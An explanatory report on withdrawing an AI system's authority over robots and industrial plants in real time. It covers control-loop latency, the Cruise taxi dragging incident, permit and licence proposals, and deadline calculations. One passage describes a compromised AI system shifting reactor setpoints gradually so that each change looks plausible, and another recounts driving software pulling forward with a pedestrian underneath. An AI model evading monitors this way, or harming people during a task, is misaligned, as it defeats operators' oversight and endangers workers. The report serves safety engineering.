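# Withdrawing an AI system's authority over robots and industrial equipment in real time

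## How an AI system comes to command a machine

An AI system's *authority* over a machine is its standing permission to send commands that reach motors, valves or heaters. *Revocation* means ending or narrowing that permission, and real-time revocation does so while the machine is running. This has become a practical concern because AI systems now compute motions for robots and operating values for chemical and gas plants, in some cases with no person approving each command. Companies and regulators decide beforehand whether such a system may operate, through certificates, permits and reviews that take days or months, but a machine can injure someone in less than a second. Any faster withdrawal has to act somewhere on the path between the AI system and the moving part.

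### From a camera image to a motor

A robot arm picks up a cup by running a loop. Cameras and joint sensors take measurements. A planner turns the instruction into steps, such as reach, grasp and lift. A policy, a learned model that maps observations to actions, computes the next stretch of motion. A controller converts that motion into a torque for each joint, and a motor drive regulates the current that produces the torque. Planning can run slowly as long as the stages below it run fast. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, cites a robot hand whose planner chose finger positions ten times a second while a position controller underneath ran a thousand times a second.

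In many recent robots, a vision-language-action model (VLA) serves as the policy and sometimes does part of the planning. It takes camera images and an instruction in ordinary language and outputs robot motions. *VLALagBench* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design. A vision-language model, which can answer questions about a picture, encodes the images and the instruction. A second network, the action expert, turns that encoding into numerical commands for the robot. In several well-known VLAs, the action expert starts from random noise and refines it over repeated passes into a smooth sequence of motions.

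Vision-language-action models (VLAs) complete 1 to 10 end-to-end cycles a second, according to *UniFS* (2026). Industrial robot controllers need new input at least 500 times a second, according to *Threading Optimization for Vision-Language-Action Model Inference in Low-Cost Smart Agricultural Manipulation* (2026). Engineers bridge part of this gap with action chunks, which are sequences of future motions produced by a single run of the model. The robot carries out part of one sequence before switching to a newer one. The VLA π0, for instance, predicts 50 actions at a time. Depending on the robot, it computes a new sequence after 16 actions (every 0.8 seconds) or 25 actions (every 0.5 seconds).

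While a robot executes a chunk of actions, it relies on an old camera image. Gao and colleagues work through a case in which the model takes 100 milliseconds and the robot executes an action every 20 milliseconds. The first action is based on an image 100 milliseconds old, the second on one 120 milliseconds old, and the twenty-fifth would be based on one 580 milliseconds old. Local feedback may still correct small errors, but new camera images do not change the sequence unless something interrupts it.

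It also matters where the chunk is stored. *From Tabletop to Walking Bot* (2026) describes a four-legged robot with an arm, driven by a VLA. The arm's own controller receives ten actions, spaced a fifth of a second apart, as a single trajectory of about two seconds. The walking base accepts only momentary commands, which a separate program thread sends 50 times a second. That thread sets the velocity to zero between runs of the model. If the VLA froze, the base should stop, but the arm would finish its trajectory unless another component cancelled it.

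The joint controller itself behaves like a spring with a damper. In the form that Gao and colleagues give, the torque on each joint is

torque = K × (target angle − measured angle) + B × (target speed − measured speed) + f

where K is stiffness, B is damping and f compensates for gravity, friction or a load. Nothing in the formula depends on where the target came from or whether it makes sense. A good controller given a wrong target moves the joint to the wrong place accurately. Some policies output torques directly, and they then take on much of the work of keeping the robot stable, at the controller's own deadlines.

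The delay from sensing to movement is the total time taken to sense, prepare the data, run the model, wait in queues, cross any network, and get a response from the actuator (the motor or valve). Gao and colleagues want the probability that this total exceeds the physical deadline to stay below a stated limit, because a system with a low average delay can still have rare, damaging delays. For the same cup-moving task on an industrial arm, *vla.cpp* (2026) reports round trips ranging from 111 milliseconds to 3.65 seconds across four computing back ends. Models are also getting faster. *IMLE-VLA* (2026) reaches 55 runs a second on a single graphics processor, compared with 15 for its baseline, by generating the actions in one step instead of ten.

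Even small delays can make a robot much less likely to succeed. Wen and colleagues simulated targets moving at 0.1 metres per second and added 100 milliseconds of model latency, during which the target moves one centimetre. The success rate fell from 71.5% to 40.5% on one task and from 86.5% to 74.0% on another, partly because the robot acted on outdated images and partly because it paused while waiting for the model.

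The first of two running examples is a warehouse robot with a learned planner. Its figures come from Barak Or (2026), in *Silent Failures in Physical AI*, a literature review whose author heads a company in this field, and they are illustrative rather than measured. The robot moves down an aisle at 1.2 metres per second, about walking pace, under the instruction to go to a target pallet. It needs:

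- 0.30 m for the 0.25 seconds between perceiving an obstacle and starting to brake;
- 0.45 m to brake, at 1.6 metres per second squared;
- 0.20 m as a safety margin.

With the margin included, the robot needs 0.95 m of clear floor at that speed. Suppose a pallet blocks the view and the sensors can confirm only 0.80 m. The robot should not go ahead at that speed, even though a collision is not certain. If every figure were correct, it would stop after 0.75 m, 5 cm before the end of the confirmed floor.

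Or describes a failure in which a robot acts on an out-of-date map. The aisle looks clear on the map, so the planner proposes a shortcut. A filter that screens instructions allows it because moving to a pallet is not malicious. The low-level controller accepts the velocity because it treats the map as valid input. The robot goes ahead, and no component has crashed or reported an error.

### From a setpoint to a valve

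A chemical plant runs a slower loop of the same kind. Instruments measure temperatures, pressures, levels and flows. A distributed control system (DCS), the network of computers that runs the plant, compares each measurement with its *setpoint*, the value the plant is supposed to hold, and adjusts a valve to reduce the difference. It usually calculates the size of the adjustment by proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, which combines the current difference, its accumulated total over time and its rate of change. Many plants add advanced process control (APC), which uses a mathematical model of the process to calculate setpoints for the PID loops below it. PID loops typically recalculate about once a second and APC about once a minute, though plants differ widely.

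Yokogawa (2022), a Japanese maker of plant control systems, lists three levels of AI control in its announcement of a field test: the AI can suggest setpoints to operators, write setpoints into existing automatic loops, or set valve positions directly. The company tested direct control for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022, at a plant of the chemical company JSR. The algorithm, Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to improve a score. It controlled a distillation column, which separates liquids by their boiling points. Rain or snow could suddenly upset the column, and neither PID nor APC had been able to correct for this, so operators had been setting the valves by hand.

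FKDPP first learned on a simulator of the plant. Engineers then checked its output against live data and past operating records, including what it would have done when problems occurred, and asked veteran operators whether they were satisfied with its instructions. According to Yokogawa's later customer report, *"A world's first" is now routine*, the operators at this stage entered the AI's valve values into the DCS themselves. The output went straight to the valves, through Yokogawa's integrated control system, only after this stage. The plant kept its existing interlocks, which block an operation unless set conditions hold.

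The customer report gives more detail about withdrawal than the announcement does. Plant staff told Yokogawa that if things went wrong they could "simply stop the AI and go back to normal DCS operation". Operators had normally controlled these two valves by judgement, so the fallback was a person who still knew how to run the column. During the 35 days, several operators phoned a colleague to ask whether it was all right to stop the AI, which was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. They apparently could stop it but were unsure whether they were allowed to. The process was slow enough to allow a phone call, whereas the warehouse robot would travel more than a metre before anyone answered. Both accounts come from the vendor and a satisfied customer, and neither states how often the AI recalculated the valve positions or how long a handover would take.

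The second running example is a hypothetical chemical reactor, laid out like such plants. An AI system adjusts the reactor's temperature setpoint, and a PID loop moves a cooling valve to follow it. A separate shutdown system, with its own sensors and valves, cuts off the feed if temperature or pressure passes a fixed limit. The AI system therefore works one level higher than it did at JSR, at the middle level of Yokogawa's list. This changes what happens when someone disconnects it, because its last setpoint stays in the loop and the PID loop keeps steering the reactor towards that value until something replaces it. The shutdown system will not correct a bad setpoint as long as the reactor stays within the fixed limits.

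### Deployment in 2026

A few plants already use narrow AI controllers routinely. Yokogawa (2023) announced that ENEOS Materials, which took over the JSR unit, had agreed to adopt FKDPP officially after it had controlled the column for almost a year. Yokogawa (2025) later reported that several coordinated FKDPP agents were directly controlling acid gas removal, which strips corrosive gases out of natural gas, at Aramco's Fadhili plant in Saudi Arabia. A trade report, OGN's *Aramco, Yokogawa deploy AI agents at gas plant*, describes a phased introduction and early savings of 10 to 15 per cent in steam and in amine, the liquid that absorbs the gases.

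General-purpose robot models are less mature. In *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control*, Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen (2026) used 149 criteria for industrial use, including safety and real-time operation, to score 324 models that can handle objects. They judged industrial maturity "limited and uneven", and even the best models met only a fraction of the criteria. They used a language model to help with the scoring, which they validated against expert judgements. The survey rates published models rather than counting working robots, so it is evidence about readiness but provides little evidence of how many are already in use.

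### Ability, eligibility, authority and physical protection

Whether an AI system "can" or "may" run a machine involves four separate questions. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of safety for AI systems that act through physical hardware, makes similar distinctions between what a model can do, what the evidence supports, what the deployed system currently permits, and what local hardware will prevent.

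| Condition | What settles it | Warehouse robot | Reactor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability to do the task | Training and test results | The planner finds a route to the pallet | The AI system finds a setpoint that saves energy |
| Eligibility to do it | An eligibility check: a review, certificate, permit or licence | The site has approved this robot and software for this aisle | The plant has approved this model for this reactor and product |
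| Authority now | The enforcement point: the component that can block or replace a command | Velocity commands pass to the wheel controller | New setpoints pass to the PID loop |
| Physical protection | Hardware and safety functions independent of the AI system | An emergency stop or safety controller halts the wheels | The shutdown system cuts off the feed |

A model's ability to command a machine is easy to mistake for permission, because a capable model tends to produce plausible commands. Or's formal objection is that a command's high probability under the model does not imply that a separate authorisation function will return "authorise". That function can also modify the command, block it, switch to a fallback or refer the case to a person.

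Eligibility and authority no longer match once conditions change. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* gives the example of a skill that a robot has demonstrated in an empty workspace. The skill may need a lower speed near a person, and the system may have to refuse it altogether after a safety-relevant sensor fails. The robot's certificate is the same in all these cases. A system can also keep its authority after its eligibility lapses. If a technician fits a heavier gripper, the braking distance grows and the evidence behind the approval no longer covers the machine, yet the machine still carries out the system's commands.

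Physical protection cannot replace revocation, because it acts on quantities such as force, speed and temperature, not on the AI system's authority. The survey recommends that local force and collision protection remain independent of the task model, which should have no way to override it. This independence makes the protection valuable, but the reactor's shutdown system can still cut off the feed without revoking the AI system's authority, so the AI system's next setpoint passes as soon as the plant restarts. Revocation is complete only when commands already sent have also lost their effect. Blocking new commands at the enforcement point does not necessarily stop the machine, since the arm on the walking robot may have two seconds of trajectory left and the reactor still follows its last setpoint.

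## Why certificates and permits cannot stop a machine in time

An eligibility check can end an AI system's permission to operate, but this takes several steps. Someone has to gather evidence that the system is unsafe, and a person or body with the power to decide has to weigh it. The decision then has to reach whoever runs the machine, and they have to act on it. At full speed, the warehouse robot covers the 0.95 m of clear floor it needs in about 0.8 seconds, so a collision would be over before anyone had gathered the evidence.

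*Revocation latency* is the time from the first observable sign of trouble until the AI system's commands no longer affect the machine. It has to be shorter than the *time to harm*, which runs from the same sign until it is too late to prevent injury or damage. The steps of revocation happen one after another, so their delays add up. If gathering evidence alone takes longer than the time to harm, a faster decision cannot help.

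Some of this slowness is useful, because a regulator who suspended permits at the first suspicion would shut down many safe systems. The reactor allows more time to respond than the robot does, since a bad setpoint may take minutes to heat the vessel. That could be enough time for an operator to step in, but probably not for a review board to meet.

### The Cruise collision

A collision in San Francisco in 2023 shows how long each step can take. A human-driven Nissan struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then pulled forward about 20 feet (6 metres) with her underneath. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permit 22 days later.

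The timeline below combines the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) with two documents from an investigation that Cruise (2024) made public, a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Times are measured in seconds from when the taxi touched the pedestrian.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits the pedestrian |
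| −0.78 s | She lands in the taxi's lane; braking after this point could not have avoided contact |
| −0.25 s | The taxi begins to brake |
| 0 s | The taxi hits her at about 18.6 mph (30 km/h) |
| 1.78 s | The taxi comes to its first stop |
| 3.8 s | The taxi is moving again, and its traction control reacts to her body resisting the motion |
| 5.8 s | A mismatch in wheel rotation triggers an immediate stop |
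| 8.8 s | The taxi comes to rest |
| 3 October, 3:45 a.m. | A Cruise director tells colleagues about the second movement |
| 3 October, later | Cruise briefs the DMV, which leaves the meeting unaware of that movement |
| 13 October | The DMV receives the full video |
| 24 October, 10:28 a.m. | The DMV emails the suspension order |

Exponent concluded that the first impact may have been unavoidable, and that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided it either. The dragging was a separate failure. The taxi's software misclassified the collision as a side impact, after which it was programmed to pull over instead of making an emergency stop. The taxi was already in the outermost lane, but a map error mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software did not register its position as an acceptable place to stop.

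To prevent the dragging, the software's authority to move the taxi had to be withdrawn within about two seconds of the first stop. According to Cruise's notes of a later meeting with regulators, a remote assistant was connected to the taxi at the time but gave input only after the final stop. An onboard check for vehicle faults ended the movement after detecting one wheel turning out of step with the others. The check received no information that a person was underneath.

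Much of the regulator's delay came from the time it took to get the evidence. The taxi's cameras recorded the whole event, and the full video was available inside Cruise at 2:14 a.m. The company's system did not notify employees until 6:28 a.m., after it had uploaded the rest of the vehicle's data. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before that day's briefings. The DMV says that the video it saw ended at the first stop, and that it learned of the second movement from another agency.

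Quinn Emanuel disputes part of this account in a report commissioned by Cruise and General Motors. It found that Cruise had played, or tried to play, the full video, but that a poor internet connection may have hidden the crucial part and nobody from Cruise pointed out the movement. Its investigators interviewed no regulators, and a forensic review could not determine which video Cruise had shown. In both accounts, the DMV lacked a fact that Cruise already had. The DMV issued the order 11 days after it received the full video.

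The California DMV could suspend Cruise's permits without first holding a hearing. Its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) explains that the department can suspend permits immediately when there is an unreasonable risk to public safety. "Immediately" refers to when the order takes legal effect. The order was a letter instructing Cruise to cease commercial operations, backed by a police power to impound vehicles, so Cruise's staff or a tow truck still had to take the vehicles off the road.

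### Reporting deadlines in the European Union

European law sets time limits for the evidence step. Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system, meaning the company that puts it on the market, to report serious incidents to a national authority. The provider must report as soon as it has established that the system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely. The latest permissible dates run from when the provider, or in some cases the organisation using the system, becomes aware of the incident:

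- 2 days for a widespread infringement, or for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- 10 days for a death;
- 15 days for other serious incidents.

The provider may submit an incomplete first report. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures. If both used all their time after a non-fatal injury, the process would take 22 days, coincidentally the same as in the Cruise case.

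These duties are not yet fully in force for high-risk systems. Article 73 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 moved the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). Since Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, it will probably have little effect on robots and industrial equipment before those dates.

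### What a past check cannot know

Besides the delay after an incident, a second problem is that a check made beforehand describes conditions at the time of the check, which may change before the machine acts. Computer security specialists call this the gap between time of check and time of use. For example, a program may confirm that a file is safe, then open a different file that someone has swapped in.

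Some of these gaps last for months, as when a technician fits a heavier gripper to an approved robot. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, also describe a self-driving vehicle that responds to trouble by pulling over and waiting for instructions. The design assumes someone will be there to notice a fault, which may no longer be true once the operator uses the vehicle for deliveries with nobody inside.

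One remedy for shorter gaps is to make the check expire. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) proposes a design in which an AI agent cannot carry out high-risk actions on its own. The agent declares what it intends to do, and a central hub replies with a random identifier and a list of facts that must be verified. Independent services each check one fact, such as whether new software has passed its tests, and sign a statement containing the identifier and an expiry time. The agent cannot forge the statement or reuse it for another action. The hub checks the signatures and expiry times, then applies a fixed rule that refuses the action by default.

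Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges that expiry limits the gap but does not close it, because the fact can still change before the statement expires. If a statement that the aisle is clear were valid for one second, the warehouse robot could travel 1.2 m relying on it. For facts that can change abruptly, Salfeld-Nebgen recommends a very short validity period or another check immediately before the action.

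That advice suits the paper's two examples, releasing software and prescribing a drug, where a single decision can cover the whole act. A robot's motion, however, continues after the decision to start it. The arm on the four-legged robot described earlier follows a trajectory of about two seconds, and a person can reach into its path half a second after it starts. Even a check just before the motion starts would miss that person, so checking has to continue until the motion ends. Salfeld-Nebgen's design would have trouble checking that often because it consults several outside services for each action. Salfeld-Nebgen expects this overhead to rule out frequent routine operations, let alone the hundreds of inputs a second that an industrial robot controller needs.

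### Two proposals for permission that can end

Because a one-off approval is not enough, two recent proposals use permissions that can lapse. Neither has been tested on working machines.

*ARC* (Eide and Holt, 2026) describes a scheme called Autonomous Robotics Compliance, which has three layers: safety tests of the AI model, independent certification of the complete robot, and permission for a particular job. The permission layer, Levels of Earned Autonomy, issues *grants*, each limited to one identified robot, one class of task and one site. The same robot can hold a broad grant in a warehouse and a restrictive one in a care home.

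A grant also fixes how independently the robot may work, on a scale from A0 (a person operates it remotely) to A5 (no supervision or limits, which the scheme has no way to approve). The nature of the job caps that level. A robot that physically assists people cannot go above A2, supervised work, and the supervision must be live. A robot that keeps learning on site cannot go above A3, because its behaviour may drift from what the assessors saw.

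Every grant has a status: provisional, earned, suspended or revoked. In Eide and Holt's example, a robot that delivers meals in a care home starts with a provisional A2 grant. To earn A3, it needs at least 400 supervised hours at that site, no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours (one in 400 hours), correct use of its fallback procedure at least 98% of the time, and no unresolved near misses or more serious incidents. Eide and Holt describe these numbers as informed proposals that nobody has validated empirically.

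Some changes to a grant's status happen without a human decision. A grant that stops meeting its conditions is suspended and drops one autonomy level. A minor injury or near miss also suspends a grant. An injury that needs treatment, or any harm to a vulnerable person, revokes it.

This automation begins only after someone has classified the incident, and a nurse or doctor determines afterwards whether an injury needs treatment. The intervention rate changes even more slowly because it is measured over hundreds of hours. A drop from A3 to A2 also requires closer supervision, which changing a record does not provide.

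It is also unclear how the new status would reach the motors. Eide and Holt suggest anchoring signed assessment records on a blockchain, which would show whether anyone had altered them. They leave open who may suspend or revoke credentials, and list revocation services among the infrastructure that still needs agreement. They specify a procedure for exceptional situations, which begins with the robot securing anything it is holding, but they do not assign it to a controller separate from the AI system. For a suspension to take effect, the robot would need a component that can read the grant's status and block commands, and a rule for what happens when it cannot reach the record.

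In *AI Deployment Authorisation*, Saparning (2026) proposes a digital licence for one AI system in one use and jurisdiction. Assessors would score the deployment from 0 to 100 on five dimensions: risk, alignment with human goals and rules, effects on third parties, human control, and auditability. For approval, every score must reach a threshold, so a high score on one dimension cannot make up for a low score on another. Saparning does not say so, but a high risk score must mean low risk for this rule to make sense. Where human safety is at stake, the lower end of each score's confidence interval must also reach the threshold.

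The resulting certificate has an expiry date and a revocation status. An authority could revoke it if there was a serious incident, if it found the evidence was wrong, if the system changed beyond its approved scope, or if regulators raised the thresholds. The authority would publish the revocation through programming interfaces and a transparency log, a record designed to make later tampering detectable. Insurers, regulators and operators would all see the same status.

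A log entry stops a machine only if something on the machine checks it. A warehouse robot that checked the log once a minute could travel 72 m between checks. Saparning relies mainly on insurance for enforcement. An operator who ran a system after revocation would lose liability cover. That gives the operator a good reason to switch the robot off, but only after learning of the revocation. Saparning writes that a system drifting out of compliance becomes "legally and economically non-operational", but such a system could still be physically moving. The control score covers shutdown mechanisms, so an assessor would have checked that a way to stop the machine exists, but the proposal does not connect the revocation to that mechanism.

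### What slow checks do well

Permits and reviews still have a part in revocation. Manheim and Homewood distinguish *control*, which acts before or during operation to prevent failures, from *oversight*, which either reviews what has already happened or works through policy and governance. They argue that oversight can prevent a failure only if it can act through some form of control. They also accept that some systems, such as a car's fuel injection, run too fast for a person to supervise. Engineers manage fuel injection by defining its limits in advance and having the machine enforce them.

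Those limits should be set through slow review. The warehouse robot's top speed and its 0.20 m margin depend on the floor, the load and how people behave in the aisle. A committee can study these for a week, but a component that must respond within milliseconds can only compare a measurement with a preset limit. The caps in Eide and Holt's scheme would work as limits of this kind if a controller on the robot enforced them.

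Slow checks are also useful for detecting gradual changes. If a robot's braking distance grows by a centimetre a month as its tyres wear, a monitor that evaluates each moment separately may never trigger, but a monthly inspection would reveal the trend in time. Similarly, a rising intervention rate can show that a robot that learns on site is getting worse at its job.

The Cruise order suspended the company's commercial driverless operations in California until Cruise could show that it had corrected the deficiencies. No onboard stop could do this; the taxi's fault check ended only one movement of one vehicle. The DMV's conditions for reinstatement included a root-cause analysis and a demonstration that Cruise had tested its changes. Without such requirements, a machine that has stopped safely can restart with the same defect, so recovery after suspension needs its own rules.

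Manheim and Homewood list further benefits of reviewing failures after the event: managers have a reason to reduce risk beforehand, the company can avoid repeating the failure, and other companies are warned. These benefits depend on someone detecting and disclosing the failure. The DMV cited Cruise's omission as a separate ground for the suspension because the omission had hindered the department in judging whether the vehicles were safe. Review also works best where someone can undo the damage, as a bank often can after a fraudulent payment but a regulator cannot after an injury.

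### Whether automation would remove the delay

In *Governing at Machine Speed*, Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi (2026) argue that office computer systems need software to make decisions that people make too slowly. They cite a report of intruders moving from one computer to another within 27 seconds, too fast for a person to notice an alert, evaluate it and cut off access. In their design, a gateway would intercept each interaction with an AI system, classify its risk, and then permit, modify or block it, or refer it to a person. They aim to do this in under 100 milliseconds. Nobody has built or tested the system, and the target is based on the performance of similar gateways for ordinary web traffic.

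Even if a robot could meet the target, the decision would still take a tenth of a second, down from days. In those extra 100 milliseconds before braking, the warehouse robot would travel 12 cm, and in the earlier example it had only 5 cm of confirmed floor to spare. Any case that the gateway referred to a person would take as long as that person needed to decide.

The decision would still have to reach the motors. A gateway can block only the commands that pass through it, and it can react to a person in the aisle only if it receives current measurements. An automated permit check that received both the commands and the measurements would be a monitor joined to an enforcement point. It would have to meet the machine's deadlines even when the network failed, and the certificate would only supply its rules.

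Automation helps least with the quality of the evidence. Even if the DMV had received a live feed from the Cruise taxi and could have suspended its permit in 100 milliseconds, the feed would have reported a side collision followed by the programmed response, because the software had classified the impact that way. After the impact, the software neither classified nor tracked the pedestrian, even though a camera still showed her legs. A regulator relying on the software's output would probably have let the taxi pull over.

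A simpler rule might have worked better, one requiring the taxi to stay where it was after hitting anything other than a vehicle until a person had looked. The taxi had detected that it had hit something, and Exponent observed that an attentive human driver would not have driven on without investigating. The taxi could have followed this rule without knowing where the pedestrian was. The drawback is that some taxis would block traffic after harmless bumps. People can weigh that drawback in a slow review, but the resulting rule has to run inside the taxi.

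## Working out how quickly authority must end

A rule that runs inside the machine needs a deadline. To set one, engineers add up the delays between the first observable sign of trouble and a safe machine:

- detection: a sensor registers the sign and a monitor recognises it as trouble;
- decision: the monitor concludes that authority must end;
- transmission: that decision travels to the enforcement point;
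- actuation: the enforcement point blocks the AI system's commands, and a brake or valve begins to respond;
- physical response: the robot slows down, or the reactor cools.

Revocation latency covers every stage except the physical response, which must also finish before the injury or damage would occur. The time to harm therefore ends when the physical response must begin, which is before the injury. If a robot is moving towards a person one metre away and needs more than a metre to stop, withdrawing the AI system's authority can no longer prevent a collision.

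### The same constraint in three industries

*Process safety time* is the period from a failure in a process or its control system to the hazardous event that follows if the safety function, such as a reactor's automatic feed cut-off, does not act. Primatech's *Changes in the second edition of IEC 61511* gives this as the definition in IEC 61511, the standard for safety systems in process plants. The period depends only on the process, so a faster shutdown system does not lengthen it. The shutdown must also allow for lag, such as the time a vessel takes to cool.

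The more general standard IEC 61508, as quoted in Analog Devices' *The Importance of Time*, ends the period at the deadline for completing the protective action. If a vessel keeps heating after the feed has stopped, that deadline falls before the hazardous event. Two engineers can therefore use the same term for different lengths of time.

The equivalent for road vehicles is the *fault-tolerant time interval* (FTTI). ISO 26262, the safety standard for vehicle electronics, defines it as the minimum time from a fault in an electrical or electronic system to a possible hazardous event (Jones, Gangadhar and colleagues, *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals*, 2024). The system must detect the fault and reach a safe state before the FTTI ends. *Centralization potential of automotive E/E architectures* (2024) states that spreading a function over many components adds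 delay, while moving it into one central computer saves time but creates a single point of failure.

Machine builders work in distances. ISO 13855 covers the placing of safeguards such as light curtains, which are rows of beams that stop a machine when someone interrupts them. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024) defines the *separation distance* as the minimum distance between safeguard and hazard that keeps a person from reaching the hazard before the dangerous function has ceased. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a page by a maker of safety equipment, gives the formula:

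S = K × T + D + Z

K is the speed of approach, 1.6 m/s for walking and 2.0 m/s for a hand or arm. T is the overall response time, from the moment the sensor triggers until the machine is safe. D allows for how far a body part can get past the safeguard before triggering it, and Z covers other uncertainties, such as measurement error and weakening brakes. If a cutting machine stops 0.2 seconds after the sensor triggers, a hand could travel 0.4 m in that time, so the light curtain must be at least 0.4 m plus D and Z from the blade. If D and Z are ignored, the hand takes S divided by K to reach the blade, and T must not exceed that time.

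| Quantity | Clock starts | Clock ends | What must fit in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process safety time | A failure in the process or its control system | The hazardous event | The safety function's response and the process lag |
| Fault-tolerant time interval | A fault in the vehicle's electronics | The earliest possible hazardous event | Detecting the fault and reaching a safe state |
| Separation distance, divided by approach speed | The safeguard detects a person | The person could reach the hazard | The control system's response and the machine's stopping time |

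The definitions for process plants and vehicles measure time from a failure. This suits AI systems poorly, because a learned planner can choose a dangerous route while all its hardware and software work as built. ISO (2018), in its guidelines to the vehicle standard, excludes the nominal performance of electronic systems, meaning how well they do their job when nothing has failed. For revocation, time has to be measured from the first observable sign of trouble, whether or not anything has failed.

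The end of the interval can also be hard to determine. Jones and colleagues write that engineers can record exactly when a fault occurred but have to judge subjectively when the hazardous event begins. They propose scoring the danger of a collision from 0 to 100, using factors such as distance, relative speed and visibility. The event begins when the score crosses a threshold, which people still have to agree on, and the fault tolerant time interval (FTTI) is the shortest time between the fault and that crossing. The problem is harder for commercial trucks, because the many companies that develop a truck's electronics have to agree, according to *Leveraging Risk Tolerances and Simple Kinematics to Quantify Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2021).

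### The warehouse robot

Or gives the distance a robot needs as

d = vτ + v²/(2a) + margin

where v is its speed, τ is the delay before braking starts and a is its braking deceleration. The warehouse robot's 0.95 m came from this formula, with v = 1.2 m/s, τ = 0.25 s, a = 1.6 m/s² and a margin of 0.20 m. Braking accounts for 0.45 m of it.

To set a deadline for revocation, the designer starts from the clearance and solves for τ. If the sensors can confirm 2.0 m of clear floor:

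τ = (2.0 − 0.20 − 0.45) / 1.2 = 1.125 s

With a measured clearance of 2.0 m, detection, decision, transmission and actuation must fit into about 1.1 seconds. The calculation can also subtract the uncertainty in that measurement. If the clearance could be wrong by 0.3 m, the robot has only 1.7 m to rely on, and the deadline falls to about 0.9 seconds.

Calculating this in distance is more accurate than adding up seconds. At full speed, the robot would reach the edge of its margin in 1.5 seconds, and it takes 0.75 seconds to brake. Subtracting the braking time leaves 0.75 seconds for everything else, which is stricter than necessary because the robot covers half as much distance while braking as it would in the same time at full speed.

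ISO 13855 has its own calculation for a hazard that moves, and it agrees with Or's. In the version that Pilz gives, the designer takes the distance the machine would cover at full speed during the whole response and subtracts what it saves by slowing down. For the warehouse robot the whole response lasts 1.0 second, made up of 0.25 seconds before braking and 0.75 seconds of braking:

1.2 × 1.0 − ½ × 1.6 × 0.75² = 0.75 m

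Or's formula also gives 0.75 m before the margin. The ISO version adds a term, zero here, for a machine that may still be speeding up when the sensor triggers.

The ISO calculation then adds the distance a person may walk towards the robot, which Or's example leaves out because a pallet doesn't move. At 1.6 m/s, a person covers another 1.6 m during that second. With the same 0.20 m margin, the robot needs 2.55 m.

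If the person is 2.0 m away, almost no time remains. During braking, the robot covers 0.45 m and the person 1.2 m. Subtracting the margin leaves 0.15 m, which the two close in about 0.05 seconds. The deadline was 1.1 seconds for a pallet at the same distance. This calculation assumes that the person keeps walking straight at the robot until it stops, which many people would not do. But ISO 13855 does not cover running, jumping or falling, and it applies only to people aged 14 and over. The calculation needs a higher approach speed for a site where people run.

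### The reactor

Suppose the AI system writes a setpoint for the reactor that is too high, and the temperature starts to rise by 2 °C a minute. If the vessel can tolerate 30 °C above its normal temperature, it reaches that limit after 15 minutes.

Suppose also that the temperature keeps rising at the same rate for three minutes after the cooling valve opens further. The AI system must then lose its authority, and the PID loop must have a safe setpoint, within 12 minutes. If the separate shutdown system cuts off the feed at 20 °C above normal, it will do so after 10 minutes. Avoiding that shutdown means correcting the setpoint within seven minutes.

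The fifteen-minute estimate also depends on the temperature rising steadily, but some reactions give off heat faster as they get hotter. If the rate of heating doubled with every 10 °C, the reactor would reach its limit in a little over six minutes. A designer who extrapolates from the first few minutes would overestimate the time available.

The AI system can also shorten the interval. The essay *Why Protecting the AI Is Not the Same as Protecting the Process* (Koelemij, 2026) describes a compromised AI system in a process plant that moves setpoints gradually, so that each change looks plausible but together they reduce the margin to hazardous operation. An optimiser that saves energy by running the reactor warmer could have the same effect without an attack. If it raised the normal temperature by 10 °C over a month, the same fault would leave 10 minutes instead of 15. The deadline must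 therefore follow the current operating temperature, or a fixed limit must prevent the AI system from reducing the margin.

### Several deadlines at one site

The same chemical plant may contain a compressor that allows only seconds to respond. If the flow through a compressor falls too low, the gas ahead of it can push back through it, and the flow may reverse repeatedly. This is called surge, and it can damage the compressor. Opening a recycle valve restores the flow. Suppose surge would begin two seconds after the flow first drops, and the valve takes one second to open. That leaves one second to detect the drop, decide to act and send the command. A control loop that recalculates once a second could take up that whole second waiting for its next cycle.

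| Hazard (illustrative figures) | Time available before the physical response must begin |
|---|---|
| Robot, person approaching from 2.0 m | 0.05 s |
| Robot, pallet at 2.0 m | 1.1 s |
| Compressor surge | 2 s, of which the valve takes 1 s |
| Reactor overheating | 12 min |

These deadlines differ by a factor of more than 10,000. A 0.05-second deadline for every monitor would rule out slower checks that might recognise a bad setpoint, while a one-minute deadline for every monitor would protect only the reactor. A human or AI reviewer who needs ten seconds could help with the reactor but nothing else in the table.

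How urgently a machine needs protection depends on more than the amount of energy it stores. In *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics*, Sakharov (2026) makes this argument about the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. Its beams, magnets and liquid helium all store energy, but the danger also depends on how fast the energy can escape and how small a volume receives it.

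Some sites build separate protection systems for different speeds. *The upgrade of EAST Safety and Interlock system* (2020) describes how engineers at EAST, an experimental fusion device, divided the safety and interlock system into three parts by response time. Programmable logic controllers, the standard industrial control computers, handle responses slower than one millisecond. Faster electronics act within 50 microseconds, and hardwired circuits respond fastest.

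### Average and worst-case delays

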